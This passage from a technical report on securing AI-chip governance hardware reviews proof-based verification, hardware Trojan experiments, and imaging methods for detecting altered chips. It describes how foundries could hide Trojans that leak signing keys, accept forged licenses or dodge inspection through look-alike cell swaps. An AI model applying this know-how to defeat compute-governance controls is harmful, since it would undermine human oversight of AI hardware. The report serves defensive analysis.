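To get a wrong answer accepted, the prover has to send a false polynomial at some step. Two different polynomials of degree D agree on at most D points, so a check at a random point catches the false one with probability at least 1 − D/p. For a computation with 20 layers of 16,384 gates each, and p close to 2^61, Wahby and colleagues' formula gives a chance below 1 in 10^15 of accepting a wrong answer, however much computing power the prover has. Leaving out constant factors, the verifier performs about 33,000 steps, compared with about 328,000 to run the computation.

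Producing the proofs takes far more work than the computation alone, so the approach is worthwhile only if the prover's technology is much more advanced than the verifier's. Wahby and colleagues estimate that one multiplication uses 220 nanojoules at 350 nanometers and 0.21 at 45, about a thousandfold difference. They modeled a 350-nanometer verifier paired with a 7-nanometer prover and compared it with a single trusted chip at 350 nanometers. Zebra roughly matched the trusted chip on a number-theoretic transform (a relative of the Fourier transform) with 1,024 points, and did two to three times better on larger ones. It did about twice as well as the trusted chip on several hundred parallel operations from elliptic-curve cryptography. In general, Zebra outperformed the trusted chip only when the technology gap was more than a decade and the computation involved tens of thousands of operations.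 Even then, it was orders of magnitude less efficient than using the fast chip without proofs.

Zebra also needs a supply of precomputed data, because evaluating add and mult at random points is slow. At 10,000 runs per second, a 10-terabyte drive of this data would last about a day. *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing*, a 2017 follow-up by Wahby, Ji and colleagues, calls this daily delivery of drives "preposterous" and includes precomputation in the comparison. Their system, Giraffe, breaks even on operating costs with about 30 copies of the same computation running in parallel, but still requires a large technology gap.

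That gap is a problem for mature-node AI chips. Foundries began mass production at 28 nanometers around 2011, so a verifier more than a decade behind would be at roughly 130 nanometers or older. A country with a trusted foundry at 65 nanometers would probably do better to make the whole chip there. The license check is small enough to put directly on a trusted chip, without any proofs. Proofs would be more useful for confirming that an AI chip performed the computation its owner declared. They work well for matrix multiplication, but many neural networks also compare numbers, and those comparisons take a lot of computation to prove. Proofs also do not prevent leaks, since a chip could give correct answers while revealing a secret key through its power draw.

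### Whether proofs can cover analog results

Zebra's verifier checks exact equality, so it would reject an honest analog chip whose answer was slightly off. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) allows small differences in each round. A dishonest prover can exploit this by making a large error look a little smaller in every round, so the tolerance per round must be far smaller than the error the verifier is meant to rule out.

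The proof requires far more precision than analog hardware can provide. To check the inner product of two lists of about a billion numbers with at least an even chance of catching a wrong answer, Bitan and colleagues need a tolerance 2^111 times smaller than the error. Reducing the chance of missing the error to about one in a billion raises that factor to 2^227. Analog chips typically compute to around 8 bits, or one part in 256. If the tolerance were loose enough to accept an analog result, the proof would rule out only extremely large errors.

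Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, extend the approach from single sums to whole computations. They prove that extra precision roughly proportional to the number of layers is enough. For a circuit of about a million gates, their efficient prover needs gate values about 49 bits more precise than the messages it sends. A digital prover could reach that precision, but it would have to redo the analog chip's work, which would defeat the purpose of using the chip.

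Random checks are more promising for analog matrix multiplication. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published one method in 1977. The verifier adds up the outputs with secret random signs and compares the total with a predicted value. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and columns, this takes about 1,000 multiplications instead of a million. The method would catch a chip that returned made-up results, but it could miss a Trojan that changed a few outputs slightly. If each output has an independent error of about one unit, the total will typically be off by about 32 units, which could hide such small changes.

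### Comparing chips from rival foundries

A buyer can also order the same circuit from two foundries, run both chips on the same inputs and compare the answers. If one foundry is honest, any wrong answer from the other causes a mismatch. Two foundries that cheated separately would probably choose different triggers, so their chips would also disagree. The buyer cannot tell from two chips which one is wrong, but a third would allow a majority vote.

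Wahby and colleagues object that the comparison gives no assurance if the foundries collude, which they consider a real possibility because so few companies make the most advanced chips. The objection is weaker at mature nodes, where a buyer could choose a Chinese foundry and an American one, whose governments would have strong reasons not to share a backdoor. Dubrova and colleagues note that duplication requires a lot of extra circuitry, but a license check of about 9,000 gates is small. The larger expenses would be a second layout, a second mask set and a package that holds both chips.

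For licensing, the throttle could require approval from both chips. A Trojan in one chip could then block a valid license but could not approve a false one alone. The part that compares the chips' answers must also be trustworthy, since a Trojan there could override both. For attestation, each chip could hold its own key and the verifier could require both signatures, so stealing one key would not be enough to forge an attestation.

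Comparing analog results is less reliable, because two analog chips never produce exactly the same output. The comparison has to allow for normal variation, and a Trojan's effects could be small enough to fall within it. Governance functions are digital, so they mostly avoid this problem.

Both chips could also have the same flaw without collusion between the foundries. The two foundries may receive designs that contain the same flawed purchased block or were produced with the same compromised design tool. A backdoor in the chipmaker's own design would also be in both chips, and their outputs would then match every time.

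## Experiments that hid malicious changes in chips

An attacker at a foundry has to work from a finished layout and keep to a production schedule. Researchers have learned how hard this is by carrying out such attacks. Two of the best-known worked in chips manufactured at 65 nanometers, well within the mature-node range. Others were only simulated or laid out, which shows that a change should work but cannot confirm that it would in a manufactured chip.

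### Changing the silicon without adding anything

Foundries dope silicon, or add small amounts of other elements to it, to control how it conducts. Using the wrong one of the two types of doping in part of a logic gate can fix the gate's output permanently at 0 or 1. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013) showed in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* that such changes are enough to make a useful Trojan. The wires and transistors stay where the layout file puts them, so comparing photographs of the wiring with the layout shows no difference.

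The experiment's main target was a random-number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator stores two secret 128-bit values and encrypts one with the other to produce each random number. The Trojan freezes most of the stored bits at values the attacker chose. If 32 bits remain free, an attacker who knows the frozen values needs to try at most 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) possibilities instead of 2^128. To anyone else the numbers still look random, and they passed a set of statistical tests from the US standards agency NIST. The Trojan alters about 900 transistors and adds none.

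A governance chip that made its signing key from one of these numbers would be easy to impersonate. An attacker who could check a million candidates per second against the chip's public key would find the signing key within 72 minutes.

The second target was an encryption circuit designed not to leak its key through power draw. Changing two of its gates left every result correct but made the circuit draw extra power for certain inputs. In simulation, someone who knew about the change could use the extra power draw to recover the key. Becker and colleagues also tried common power attacks, which the altered circuit resisted about as well as the original.

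Both Trojans are simulations based on a 45-nanometer cell library. Becker and colleagues expect the hardest part of a real attack to be understanding the design and learning how the chipmaker tests it. Trippel and colleagues write that dopant-level Trojans are simple and hard to control, so tests after manufacture can detect them. A frozen bit is the kind of defect that factory tests normally look for. The random-number Trojan escapes because Intel gave testers no direct access to the generator's internal state, to keep attackers from using that access to read its secrets. Intel relies instead on a built-in self-test, and the attacker can choose frozen values that pass it. Designers of governance circuitry may restrict test access for the same reason, and their tests could then miss similar Trojans.

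A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014) that inspectors can see changes in doping after all. They examined a 180-nanometer test chip with an electron microscope, whose beam knocks electrons out of the surface and leaves it charged. Contacts connected to a large conducting region regain electrons easily and look bright, while those connected to a small region look dark. Doping determines the size of the region, so it affects the brightness. The chip used the same principle as Becker's Trojans to hide the functions of its gates from copiers, but it did not contain one of those Trojans.

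An inspector has to photograph one more layer to check the doping. Sugawara and colleagues estimate that an encryption circuit of about 15,000 gates would take 77 images, or up to 16 times as many to distinguish every combination of doping. At that rate, the 9,000-gate signature checker from the running example would take about 46 images, or up to roughly 740. Sugawara and colleagues expect the method to scale to newer processes, but their result is from a 180-nanometer chip, and the differences may not be as clear at 28 nanometers.

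### A trigger the size of one storage cell

Most dopant-level Trojans are always on, so testers may notice them. A digital trigger hides the Trojan until the attacker activates it, but takes up more space. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) avoided this trade-off with an analog trigger that stores charge in a capacitor.

Yang and colleagues attacked an open-source processor with a Trojan that contains a capacitor. Each time a chosen wire switches between 0 and 1, a little charge flows into the capacitor. The charge leaks away, so occasional switching has no effect. If the wire switches many times in quick succession, the voltage passes a threshold and the Trojan changes the stored bit that decides whether a program has full control of the machine. Ordinary programs rarely switch the wire, but an attacker's program can switch it rapidly and then take control.

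The researchers had the processor manufactured at 65 nanometers. The smaller version of the trigger takes up about as much space as one storage cell, while a digital version with the same behavior would need 91 cells. The attack worked in all ten chips they tested, at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C. A varied set of benchmark programs did not set it off. The trigger slowed the chosen wire by only about a trillionth of a second, which would be nearly impossible to measure.

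A2 is harder to detect by testing than the 64-bit trigger. It activates when a wire switches often enough within a very short time, so a tester could in principle try every input value once without activating it. In a governance chip, A2 could target the bit that records whether the license is valid.

The attacker still has to find a suitable wire and bit. Yang and colleagues had laid out the chip themselves, so they knew where to look. A foundry would first have to recover the netlist from the layout, which standard verification software can do, and then run simulations to work out what each part does. A public specification, such as one that rivals had agreed on, makes this easier.

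A2 would probably be easier to build on many other mature processes than on the 65-nanometer process that Yang and colleagues used, in which charge leaks quickly through the thin insulating layer. Older processes have thicker layers, and newer ones use materials that leak less. In the team's simulations, even a low-power version of the 65-nanometer process suited the trigger better.

### Altering a finished layout in an hour

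Perez and Pagliarini (2021), in *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, considered a single rogue foundry engineer with only a few hours to alter a layout. They inserted Trojans into four encryption circuits on a 65-nanometer chip using the engineering change order, a standard feature of chip-design software that lets engineers fix small errors without redoing the whole layout. Each Trojan leaks the circuit's secret key by slightly varying the chip's power draw.

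Researchers at TalTech, a university in Estonia, altered the layout in a little over an hour, and their attack worked on every chip tested. The university says they had spent many months refining the method beforehand. They chose fast, dense circuits as targets but always found enough gaps for their changes, even in a circuit where gates already took up 73 percent of the area.

Reading the key requires an oscilloscope and physical access to the chip. This limits the attack's use against a bank or an army, but the owner of a governed AI chip has that access. A foundry could use this method to secretly leak each chip's signing key to owners in its own country. Those owners could then fake location checks with a second device, and the AI chip itself would pass every functional test.

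### Four teams of defenders against three attackers

The attacks at 65 nanometers targeted layouts without special protection. Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, describe a contest that tested whether better layouts could keep Trojans out. Fourteen teams registered, and four passed the qualifying round. These teams had 23 designers, who spent an estimated 3,240 hours on their defenses. Three attackers spent about 1,080 hours.

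Each team received layouts of the same six encryption and hashing circuits. The smallest had about 9,700 cells, close to the size of the signature checker, and the largest had about 264,000. The defenders could change the layouts as long as the circuits did the same job, met their timing limits and followed the process's manufacturing rules. The organizers banned filler cells because an attacker can remove them without affecting the circuit.

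The defenders shrank the chips, added working logic to open areas and rerouted wires to use up free wiring space. The winning team also automated the search for better layout settings. In several layouts, gates covered more than 90 percent of the area.

The attackers designed 36 Trojans that leak secrets, corrupt results or waste power. They freed up space by shrinking oversized gates and removing nonessential ones, then inserted the Trojans with engineering change orders. The Trojans increased the number of cells by less than 0.5 percent. In its most aggressive mode, the software could also move existing gates, and it placed every Trojan in every defended layout. However, most of the resulting layouts broke manufacturing or timing rules, so a foundry could not have used them without repairs.

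After the contest, the attackers improved their software and made 108 attempts on the final layouts of the top three teams. Eighteen attempts produced a layout with no violations, compared with one under the contest methods. After trying to repair other layouts by hand, the attackers concluded that about 84 percent of attempts could succeed. That figure is partly an estimate because most of those layouts still needed manual work.

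No team removed all the free space from any circuit or kept out all the Trojans. Knechtel and colleagues conclude that earlier papers were wrong to claim that Trojans no longer fit once a layout is dense enough. The defenses still made the attackers' work much harder, and most of the defended layouts were no worse in quality than the originals.

The contest conditions make it hard to say how often a real attack would succeed. The organizers told the attackers which storage elements held secrets, whereas a foundry might have to work that out itself. The defenders could not respond to the improved attacks. But the attackers could not update their methods or make manual repairs during the contest. They also made no particular effort to hide the Trojans from later tests, so the results show that Trojans fit into hardened layouts but not that they would escape detection. The contest used an academic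 model of a 7-nanometer process, and nobody manufactured the chips.

| Experiment | Process | Size of change | Effect | Silicon made? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, random-number generator | 45 nm | About 900 transistors altered, none added | Makes secret keys guessable | No, simulated |
| Yang and colleagues | 65 nm | Under 0.08% of chip area | Gives a program full control | Yes |
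| Perez and Pagliarini | 65 nm | Extra logic in existing gaps | Leaks keys through power draw | Yes |
| Knechtel and colleagues | 7 nm | Under 0.5% more cells | Leaks secrets, corrupts results or wastes power | No, layouts only |

The basic attack works on older processes, since Perez and Pagliarini used the same kind of software at 65 nanometers. The 84 percent figure is harder to apply to them. Even with the improved software, 90 of the 108 attempts broke manufacturing rules, which are especially strict at 7 nanometers. Older processes have simpler rules, so an attacker would probably have fewer violations to repair. But the strict rules also kept the defenders from packing their layouts more tightly, so simpler rules would help both sides. At 28 or 65 nanometers, a dense layout should therefore slow an attacker down, but a chipmaker should not rely on it to keep Trojans out.

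### Trojans in analog, photonic and neuromorphic chips

Experiments on unconventional AI chips are rarer and are mostly simulations. In *SafeLight* (2024), Afifi, Thakkar and Pasricha simulated Trojans in a photonic accelerator that uses tiny ring-shaped components to control light. Trojans that disturbed a tenth of the rings cut the accuracy of image-recognition networks by about 7 to 80 percent. In *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), Raptis, Kling and colleagues simulated a Trojan in a single artificial neuron of a neuromorphic chip. A particular pattern of input pulses makes the neuron fire continuously, which disrupts the rest of the network.

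Both attacks corrupt the chip's outputs but don't affect its governance functions. They matter mainly to a buyer who worries that a rival's chips will fail at a chosen moment.

Analog Trojans could affect governance circuitry because an analog trigger can change a digital bit, as it did in A2. *LATENT* (2025) explains that such a Trojan can respond to voltage or temperature and barely affects the circuit until it is triggered. *SenTrojan* (2026) describes Trojans in analog sensors that an attacker activates with an external physical signal, without access to the software or digital circuits. The owner of an AI chip controls its power supply and cooling, and could use either to activate a Trojan. A verifier who communicates with the chip only over a network could not reproduce those conditions. Analog triggers are hard for an attacker to make reliable, because noise and differences between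 components can keep them from working or set them off by accident.

*LATENT* also uses a language model to insert Trojans into the netlists of analog circuits. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) uses a different automated method to insert Trojan-like patterns into digital netlists as large as those of commercial chips. The leading machine-learning detectors tried in the paper missed these patterns. The patterns do not change what the chip does, so the experiment tests detectors but does not demonstrate a working attack. The result suggests that detectors developed on small, handmade examples may fail on real designs.

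Saravanan, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans*, put Trojans inside standard cells and tested them on open-source benchmark designs. The foundry usually supplies these cells, so a chip built from compromised ones could match its netlist exactly. Besides comparing the chip with its netlist, inspectors would have to check the contents of each type of cell.

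### Suspected cases outside the laboratory

In 2013, Becker and colleagues noted that nobody had yet found a "real" hardware Trojan and that every known example came from academic research. Since then, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a Trojan inserted by a foundry.

*Malicious Hardware*, a web page by the research group behind A2, states that University of Cambridge researchers have reported Trojans in commercial chips. The best-known Cambridge report concerns the ProASIC3, a 130-nanometer reprogrammable chip with military and industrial uses. In 2012, Sergei Skorobogatov of Cambridge and Christopher Woods reported that the chip had undocumented functions, reachable through its test port, that could override its security. They extracted the key to these functions by analyzing the chip's power draw, and called them a backdoor. Microsemi, the American manufacturer, replied that the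 chip had no feature designed to bypass users' security, and that the company disabled the chip's internal factory-testing facility before shipping.

Skorobogatov and Woods had no evidence that a foundry had added anything, although some early press coverage blamed China. The functions appear to have been part of the manufacturer's design, and a leftover test feature is a more likely explanation than sabotage. Comparing the chip with its layout file would therefore not have revealed them. For governance circuitry, the case is more relevant to the risk from dishonest or careless chipmakers than to the risk from foundries.

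Other suspicions have even less evidence. After Israel bombed a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria in 2007, commentators speculated that a kill switch hidden in a chip had disabled Syrian radar, but nobody presented the chip as evidence. In 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese agents had added tiny spy chips to Super Micro's server boards. Super Micro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and no altered board has become public. Even if the story is true, the agents tampered with circuit boards, not with chip manufacturing.

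Counterfeiting, by contrast, is well documented. Becker and colleagues cite VisionTech, an American chip broker that prosecutors charged in 2010 with selling fake chips, many of them meant for systems such as train brakes, fighter-jet radar and missile controls. The case shows that unreliable parts can enter sensitive supply chains, but selling a fake chip takes much less skill than hiding a Trojan in a real one.

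The absence of confirmed Trojans is only weak evidence that foundries do not insert them. According to TalTech, delayering and imaging chips is uncommon and mainly interests people who already suspect a problem, so few buyers would find a Trojan. But foundries also have reasons to refrain, since a Trojan leaves physical evidence in every chip that carries it, and a foundry caught inserting one could lose customers around the world. Governments that want access to a system can often get it through software flaws, at less cost and with less risk of exposure.

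## Experiments that searched manufactured chips for changes

A buyer can look for a foundry's changes by opening a few of the delivered chips and comparing them with the layout file. This can expose a dishonest foundry but not a dishonest chipmaker. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023) ran one of the few complete public tests of this method, on chips at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometers. They published their images and software, which Dorschel and colleagues later used to look for changes that the method cannot detect.

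### From a chip to a list of suspect cells

A chip's transistors are in its bottom layer, under all the wiring. An inspector who started from the top would have to remove the wiring layer by layer, so Puschner and colleagues went in from the back:

1. A milling machine removes most of the silicon behind the circuit. A chemical then etches away the rest and exposes the underside of the standard cells.
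2. A scanning electron microscope takes several thousand overlapping images, which software stitches into one.
3. The software reads the position of every cell from the layout file and finds the same place in the image. It has to flip the image, because the microscope sees the chip from behind, and correct for small stitching errors that distort the picture.
4. The software cuts out each cell and compares it with what the file says should be there.

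The comparison relies mainly on vias, the small vertical connections between a chip's layers, which appear as bright dots. If the file shows a filler cell, which has no logic function, but the image shows the vias of a working gate, someone may have added that gate. To find replaced gates, the software compares every cell of one type with a reference cell of that type from the same chip. If a cell listed in the file as a NAND gate looks different from the reference NAND gate, a person examines it.

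Because the reference comes from the chip, the inspector needs only the type and position of each cell, not its internal layout. The design files in the public dataset *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs* contain only cell outlines and anonymous labels. A chipmaker whose confidentiality agreement covers the full layout file might get permission more easily to release a reduced file like this.

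The drawback is that a foundry could alter every copy of a cell, including the reference, and the copies would still match. *EVHA* (Al Hasan, Mostafiz and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the designer use empty space on the chip for a small test circuit that contains every type of cell. Testers check that each of these cells computes the right function, and inspectors then use a photograph of it as the reference. This would expose a cell with the wrong function, but perhaps not one that works incorrectly only under rare conditions.

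Images taken from the back of a chip also miss most of the wiring. In the running example, a foundry could reroute the wire between the meter and the throttle in an upper layer without changing any cells. To find that change, an inspector would have to delayer a chip and photograph its wiring too.

### Thirty-seven of forty changes

The researchers could not insert Trojans into existing chips, so they changed the layout files instead. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that Thorben Moos, who had designed the chips during his doctoral research, made these small changes after manufacture. His colleagues then searched for the differences without knowing where they were.

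Each file contained ten changes. In four places, a working gate became filler in the file, so the chip seemed to have an extra gate. In six places, one gate became another of the same size, so the chip seemed to have the wrong gate. Across the four chips, this made 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. Puschner and colleagues reported these results:

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
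| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area inspected | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Imaging time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Time to run the comparison | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Added gates found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced gates found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |

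The researchers found 37 of the 40 changes. The three they missed were all replaced gates on the 28-nanometer chip. There were also 517 false alarms, which would take a person about nine hours to check at one minute each. Dust and debris affected 161 cells, and on the 28-nanometer chip a speck or hair could hide a whole row. The researchers expect a clean room and a microscope designed for chips to improve the results.

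The detection rates are uncertain because so few gates were replaced. Finding three of six replaced gates is statistically consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from 12 to 88 percent. Even finding all 18 replaced gates at the older nodes is consistent with a true rate as low as 81 percent.

These rates are for single gates, and most Trojans need more than one. The 64-bit trigger from the running example needs about 63 added gates. An inspector with a 50% chance of noticing each gate would miss all of them about once in 9 × 10^18 inspections, if the misses were independent. The method should therefore work well against Trojans with digital triggers, at least when the foundry builds them from extra gates.

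At the rate Puschner and colleagues achieved at 28 nanometers, one microscope would need about five months to photograph 100 square millimeters of a chip. Al Hasan and colleagues aimed to scan a 16-square-millimeter chip at 22 nanometers in less than a day. At that rate, 100 square millimeters would take about a week. Their microscope would first scan the whole area quickly, then return to the important parts at higher resolution.

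Inspecting only the governance circuitry would be fast. At 65 nanometers, the microscope could photograph the 9,000-gate signature checker in about ten minutes. But a foundry could put a Trojan elsewhere, for example where the throttle controls the rest of the chip, so an inspector would need to photograph all the digital logic to rule this out.

### Gates that look the same

Better images would not necessarily have caught the three missed changes, because some gates with different functions may look the same. Dorschel and colleagues tested this with the images from all four chips. For each type of cell, they lined up 50 photographed copies and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed dust and noise. They then compared every two types that had the same width but different functions, after shifting one pattern to line up as many vias as possible. The similarity score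 is

S = M / (M + U)

where M is the number of vias that match and U is the number in either cell that have no match. For example, two versions of an OR gate with 12 matching vias and four unmatched ones have a score of 12/16, or 0.75. If two cells score 1, their vias cannot tell them apart.

Five pairs scored 1 at 28 nanometers. Four consist of an inverter, which flips a signal, and a buffer, which passes it on unchanged. The fifth is an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when they are the same. The 90-nanometer library had one pair that scored 1, also XOR and XNOR. The 40-nanometer library had one too, a cell that supplies a constant 1 and a cell that supplies a constant 0. The highest score at 65 nanometers was 0.97.

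Older processes therefore have fewer look-alike pairs, but not always fewer cells that belong to one. The single pair at 90 nanometers accounts for about 8,300 cells, or 1.8 percent of the cells on that chip. The five pairs at 28 nanometers account for about 9,600, or 0.7 percent, and the pair at 40 nanometers for only 31. Dorschel and colleagues examined one library per node, so another foundry's cells may be easier or harder to tell apart. They cite an earlier study of a 55-nanometer library that found no identical via patterns.

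To show what an attacker could do with these pairs, Dorschel and colleagues designed Trojans for Ibex, an open-source processor. They swapped two inverter and buffer cells in a 28-nanometer layout and three XOR and XNOR cells in a 65-nanometer one. In both layouts, the swaps make the circuit that checks whether a program may perform a protected operation always allow it, so any program could read the processor's secret keys. The replacement cells connect at the same points as the originals, so no wires had to move. The layouts passed the usual checks of manufacturing rules and wiring, and simulations confirmed that the circuits worked. Nobody manufactured the chips, but the dataset already contained photographs of almost all the cells involved.

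A careful inspector might catch the 65-nanometer swaps. For most of the ten closest pairs at that node, the new method missed at most about a fifth of swaps, but for two pairs it missed about half.

Both Trojans are always on, so a tester could expose them by running an ordinary program that attempts a protected operation. Similarly, a few swapped gates might make a chip accept every license, but a tester would discover this by trying one forged license. To hide the change, the attacker would need to add a trigger, and an inspector could find its extra gates by imaging the chip. For a license check, simple tests and imaging therefore each catch much of what the other misses. A random-number generator is harder to protect, because testers have no correct output to compare its numbers with.

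A chipmaker can avoid the look-alike cells altogether. Dorschel and colleagues told the design software not to use the nine cell types in the five pairs at 28 nanometers. This made the Ibex design 0.013 percent larger, worsened its timing by 0.047 percent, and increased its power use by 0.022 percent. The foundry could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer look like any cell in the design file. The chipmaker has to analyze each cell library only once, and can do it from the foundry's files if the foundry shares them. With overhead this small, there is little reason not to exclude look-alike cells from governance circuitry.

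The new scoring method also found all 24 replaced gates in the original test, including the three that Puschner and colleagues had missed. It reduced the false alarms for replaced gates from 343 to 91 at 28 nanometers, but at 65 nanometers it produced more than 5,000 false alarms because the software mistook bright spots in the images for vias. Dorschel and colleagues therefore recommend using the old and new methods together. Three of the researchers, including Moos, worked on both studies, so a test on chips that the developers have never seen would be more convincing. Neither method looks for dopant-level Trojans, which require a different kind of electron-microscope image.

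### X-rays and infrared light

Electron microscopy destroys the chip, so the inspected chip can't be used. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, adds that even if the inspection is non-destructive, someone could tamper with the chip or swap it on its way back from a distant laboratory.

X-ray tomography combines X-ray images taken from many angles into a three-dimensional image, which includes the wiring that electron microscopy from the back of the chip misses. IARPA funded work on it through the Rapid Analysis of Various Emerging Nanoelectronics (RAVEN) program. *A tabletop x-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging* (Szypryt, Nakamura and colleagues, 2022) describes an instrument that NIST and Sandia National Laboratories developed with this funding. One of its intended uses is checking chips from outside manufacturers. An electron beam strikes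 a thin layer of platinum on the back of the chip and produces X-rays a few micrometers from the circuit. Copper wires absorb more of the X-rays than the insulation around them, so a detector on the far side can record the wires' shapes.

*Nanoscale Three-Dimensional Imaging of Integrated Circuits Using a Scanning Electron Microscope* (Nakamura, Szypryt and colleagues, 2024) describes an instrument that imaged details as small as 160 nanometers in six layers of a 130-nanometer chip. According to the paper, the instrument can scan different parts of a flat sample, whereas most laboratory instruments with comparable resolution require the user to cut out a tiny piece and destroy the rest. Being able to scan different parts helps in a search for Trojans, because the inspector does not know in advance where to look.

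The original detector needed more than 200 hours to scan one small region. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, scanned the same region in just over 10 hours with a commercial detector and found that two hours of data would have been enough. Their images resolve details of 75 to 80 nanometers. But the region contained only about 360 square micrometers of circuit, so at two hours per region, a full square millimeter would take nearly eight months. The sample would also be unusable as a chip, because the researchers had removed its upper layers, thinned its silicon to about 9 micrometers and coated it with platinum.

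Synchrotrons, particle accelerators that produce very intense X-rays, give sharper images. Kang, Jiang and colleagues used one in Switzerland to scan a 16-nanometer chip, as described in *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023). Scanning a region of about 1,000 square micrometers took 11.1 hours. They used a neural network to reconstruct the circuit from one-sixteenth of the viewing angles, which would reduce the scan to about 42 minutes. The network fills in missing information with structures that fit the measurements, which could be risky in a search for Trojans because the inspector is looking for something unexpected. The study did not test the method on altered chips. According to Fonseca and colleagues, other researchers have reached a resolution of 4 nanometers at a synchrotron.

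Huang's infrared method is far cheaper and leaves the chip in its product. Silicon is transparent to infrared light with wavelengths above about 1,000 nanometers, and an ordinary digital camera with its infrared filter removed can detect some of this light. Huang shines the light through the back of a chip and photographs the reflection from the lowest metal layer, with exposures of several seconds. The packaging must leave the back of the silicon exposed, as several common types do. On a chip attached to a circuit board, each pixel covered about 1.7 micrometers, while a logic gate at 28 nanometers is about 0.8 micrometers tall. The images show memory blocks and the outlines of logic areas but not single gates.

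| Method | Finest detail | Time per square millimeter | Does the chip survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope, from the back (Puschner and colleagues) | Single vias at 28 nm | 12 to 50 hours | No |
| Laboratory X-rays (Fonseca and colleagues) | 75 to 80 nm | About 28,000 hours, or 5,500 with less data | No, after thinning and coating |
| Synchrotron X-rays (Kang and colleagues) | Roughly 20 to 30 nm | About 11,000 hours, or 700 with the neural network | In principle, but it has to travel |
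| Infrared camera (Huang) | 1 to 2 micrometers | Seconds | Yes |

The X-ray and synchrotron times are extrapolated from much smaller regions and leave out most of the computing time. They suggest that X-rays are currently practical for examining a suspicious spot but not for searching a whole chip. Of the four methods, only electron microscopy can check every gate in a reasonable time.

Infrared images could be most useful for checking whether the governance circuitry is present. At 65 nanometers, the signature checker would be about 120 micrometers across, or roughly 70 pixels in Huang's image. An inspector with a reference photograph could probably see that a chipmaker had left it out, but would not detect a decoy with the same outline. The inspector could leave the chip on its board, but would have to remove a large AI chip's cooling equipment.

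Huang suggests combining infrared images with a self-test in which the chip computes a number from its internal state. A Trojan would need extra storage cells to fake the right number, and the designer could make the test demanding enough that those cells would show up in the image. Huang estimates that a few bits of stored state would be enough at 28 nanometers, but calls this a rough calculation and does not test it on a Trojan.

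### How many chips to inspect

Destructive inspection can cover only a sample of the chips. Let f be the share of chips that someone has altered and d the chance that an inspection reveals the change in an altered chip. Each randomly chosen chip then has a chance f × d of exposing the alteration. If the inspector examines n chips from a large batch, the chance of exposing it at least once is

1 − (1 − f × d)^n

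If 1 percent of chips are altered and inspections never miss a change, inspecting 299 chips gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip. The table shows how many chips must be inspected for the same chance in other cases. A detection chance of 70 percent matches the result of Puschner and colleagues, who found seven of ten changes at 28 nanometers.

| Share of chips altered | d = 100% | d = 70% | d = 50% |
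|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 5% | 59 | 85 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 427 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,279 | 5,990 |

A change in the masks appears in every chip, so reliably inspecting one chip would be enough to find it. Finding a change made to only a few chips takes much longer. At 36 hours per chip, the time needed at 28 nanometers, photographing 299 chips would occupy one microscope for about 15 months and cover only about one square millimeter of each. If none of them showed a change, the inspector could be fairly confident that fewer than 1 percent of all the chips were altered, but hundreds of chips in a shipment of 100,000 could still be altered.

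A foundry could make a second mask set and use it for only some of the wafers, so the inspector should choose chips from many production batches. Masks for small chips also usually hold several copies of the design, and the foundry could alter just one. If it altered one of 20 copies, 5 percent of the chips would carry the Trojan, and the inspector would need about 59 samples for a 95 percent chance of including an altered chip. Owners who tamper with individual chips can affect an even smaller share.

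The formula also assumes that the inspector chooses chips at random and that nobody can predict the choice. If the chipmaker supplied the samples, it could send only unaltered chips. An inspector should therefore take samples from chips already delivered or in use.

Repeated inspections help less when they all miss the change for the same reason. The formula assumes that each inspection is an independent chance to notice the change, which is reasonable if dust or a blurred image caused the misses. But if the foundry swapped two cells that look identical, d is zero for every chip, and examining a thousand chips would be no better than examining one. Removing look-alike cells from the design can therefore increase confidence more than enlarging the sample.

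### Analog and photonic parts

The comparison works well for digital logic because a chip contains many copies of a few hundred cell types, arranged in rows, and each cell is either the right type or the wrong one. But engineers often draw analog circuits by hand, with few repeated parts. Al Hasan and colleagues write that most techniques for finding Trojans apply only to digital circuits and that none suits analog or mixed-signal devices.

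An inspector could still compare the shapes in an analog circuit with the layout file. This should reveal an extra component, such as the A2 trigger, but it would be much less effective against a small change to a component that belongs there. For example, a slightly narrower transistor can make a calculation less accurate, and the inspector would have to distinguish deliberate narrowing from normal manufacturing variation.

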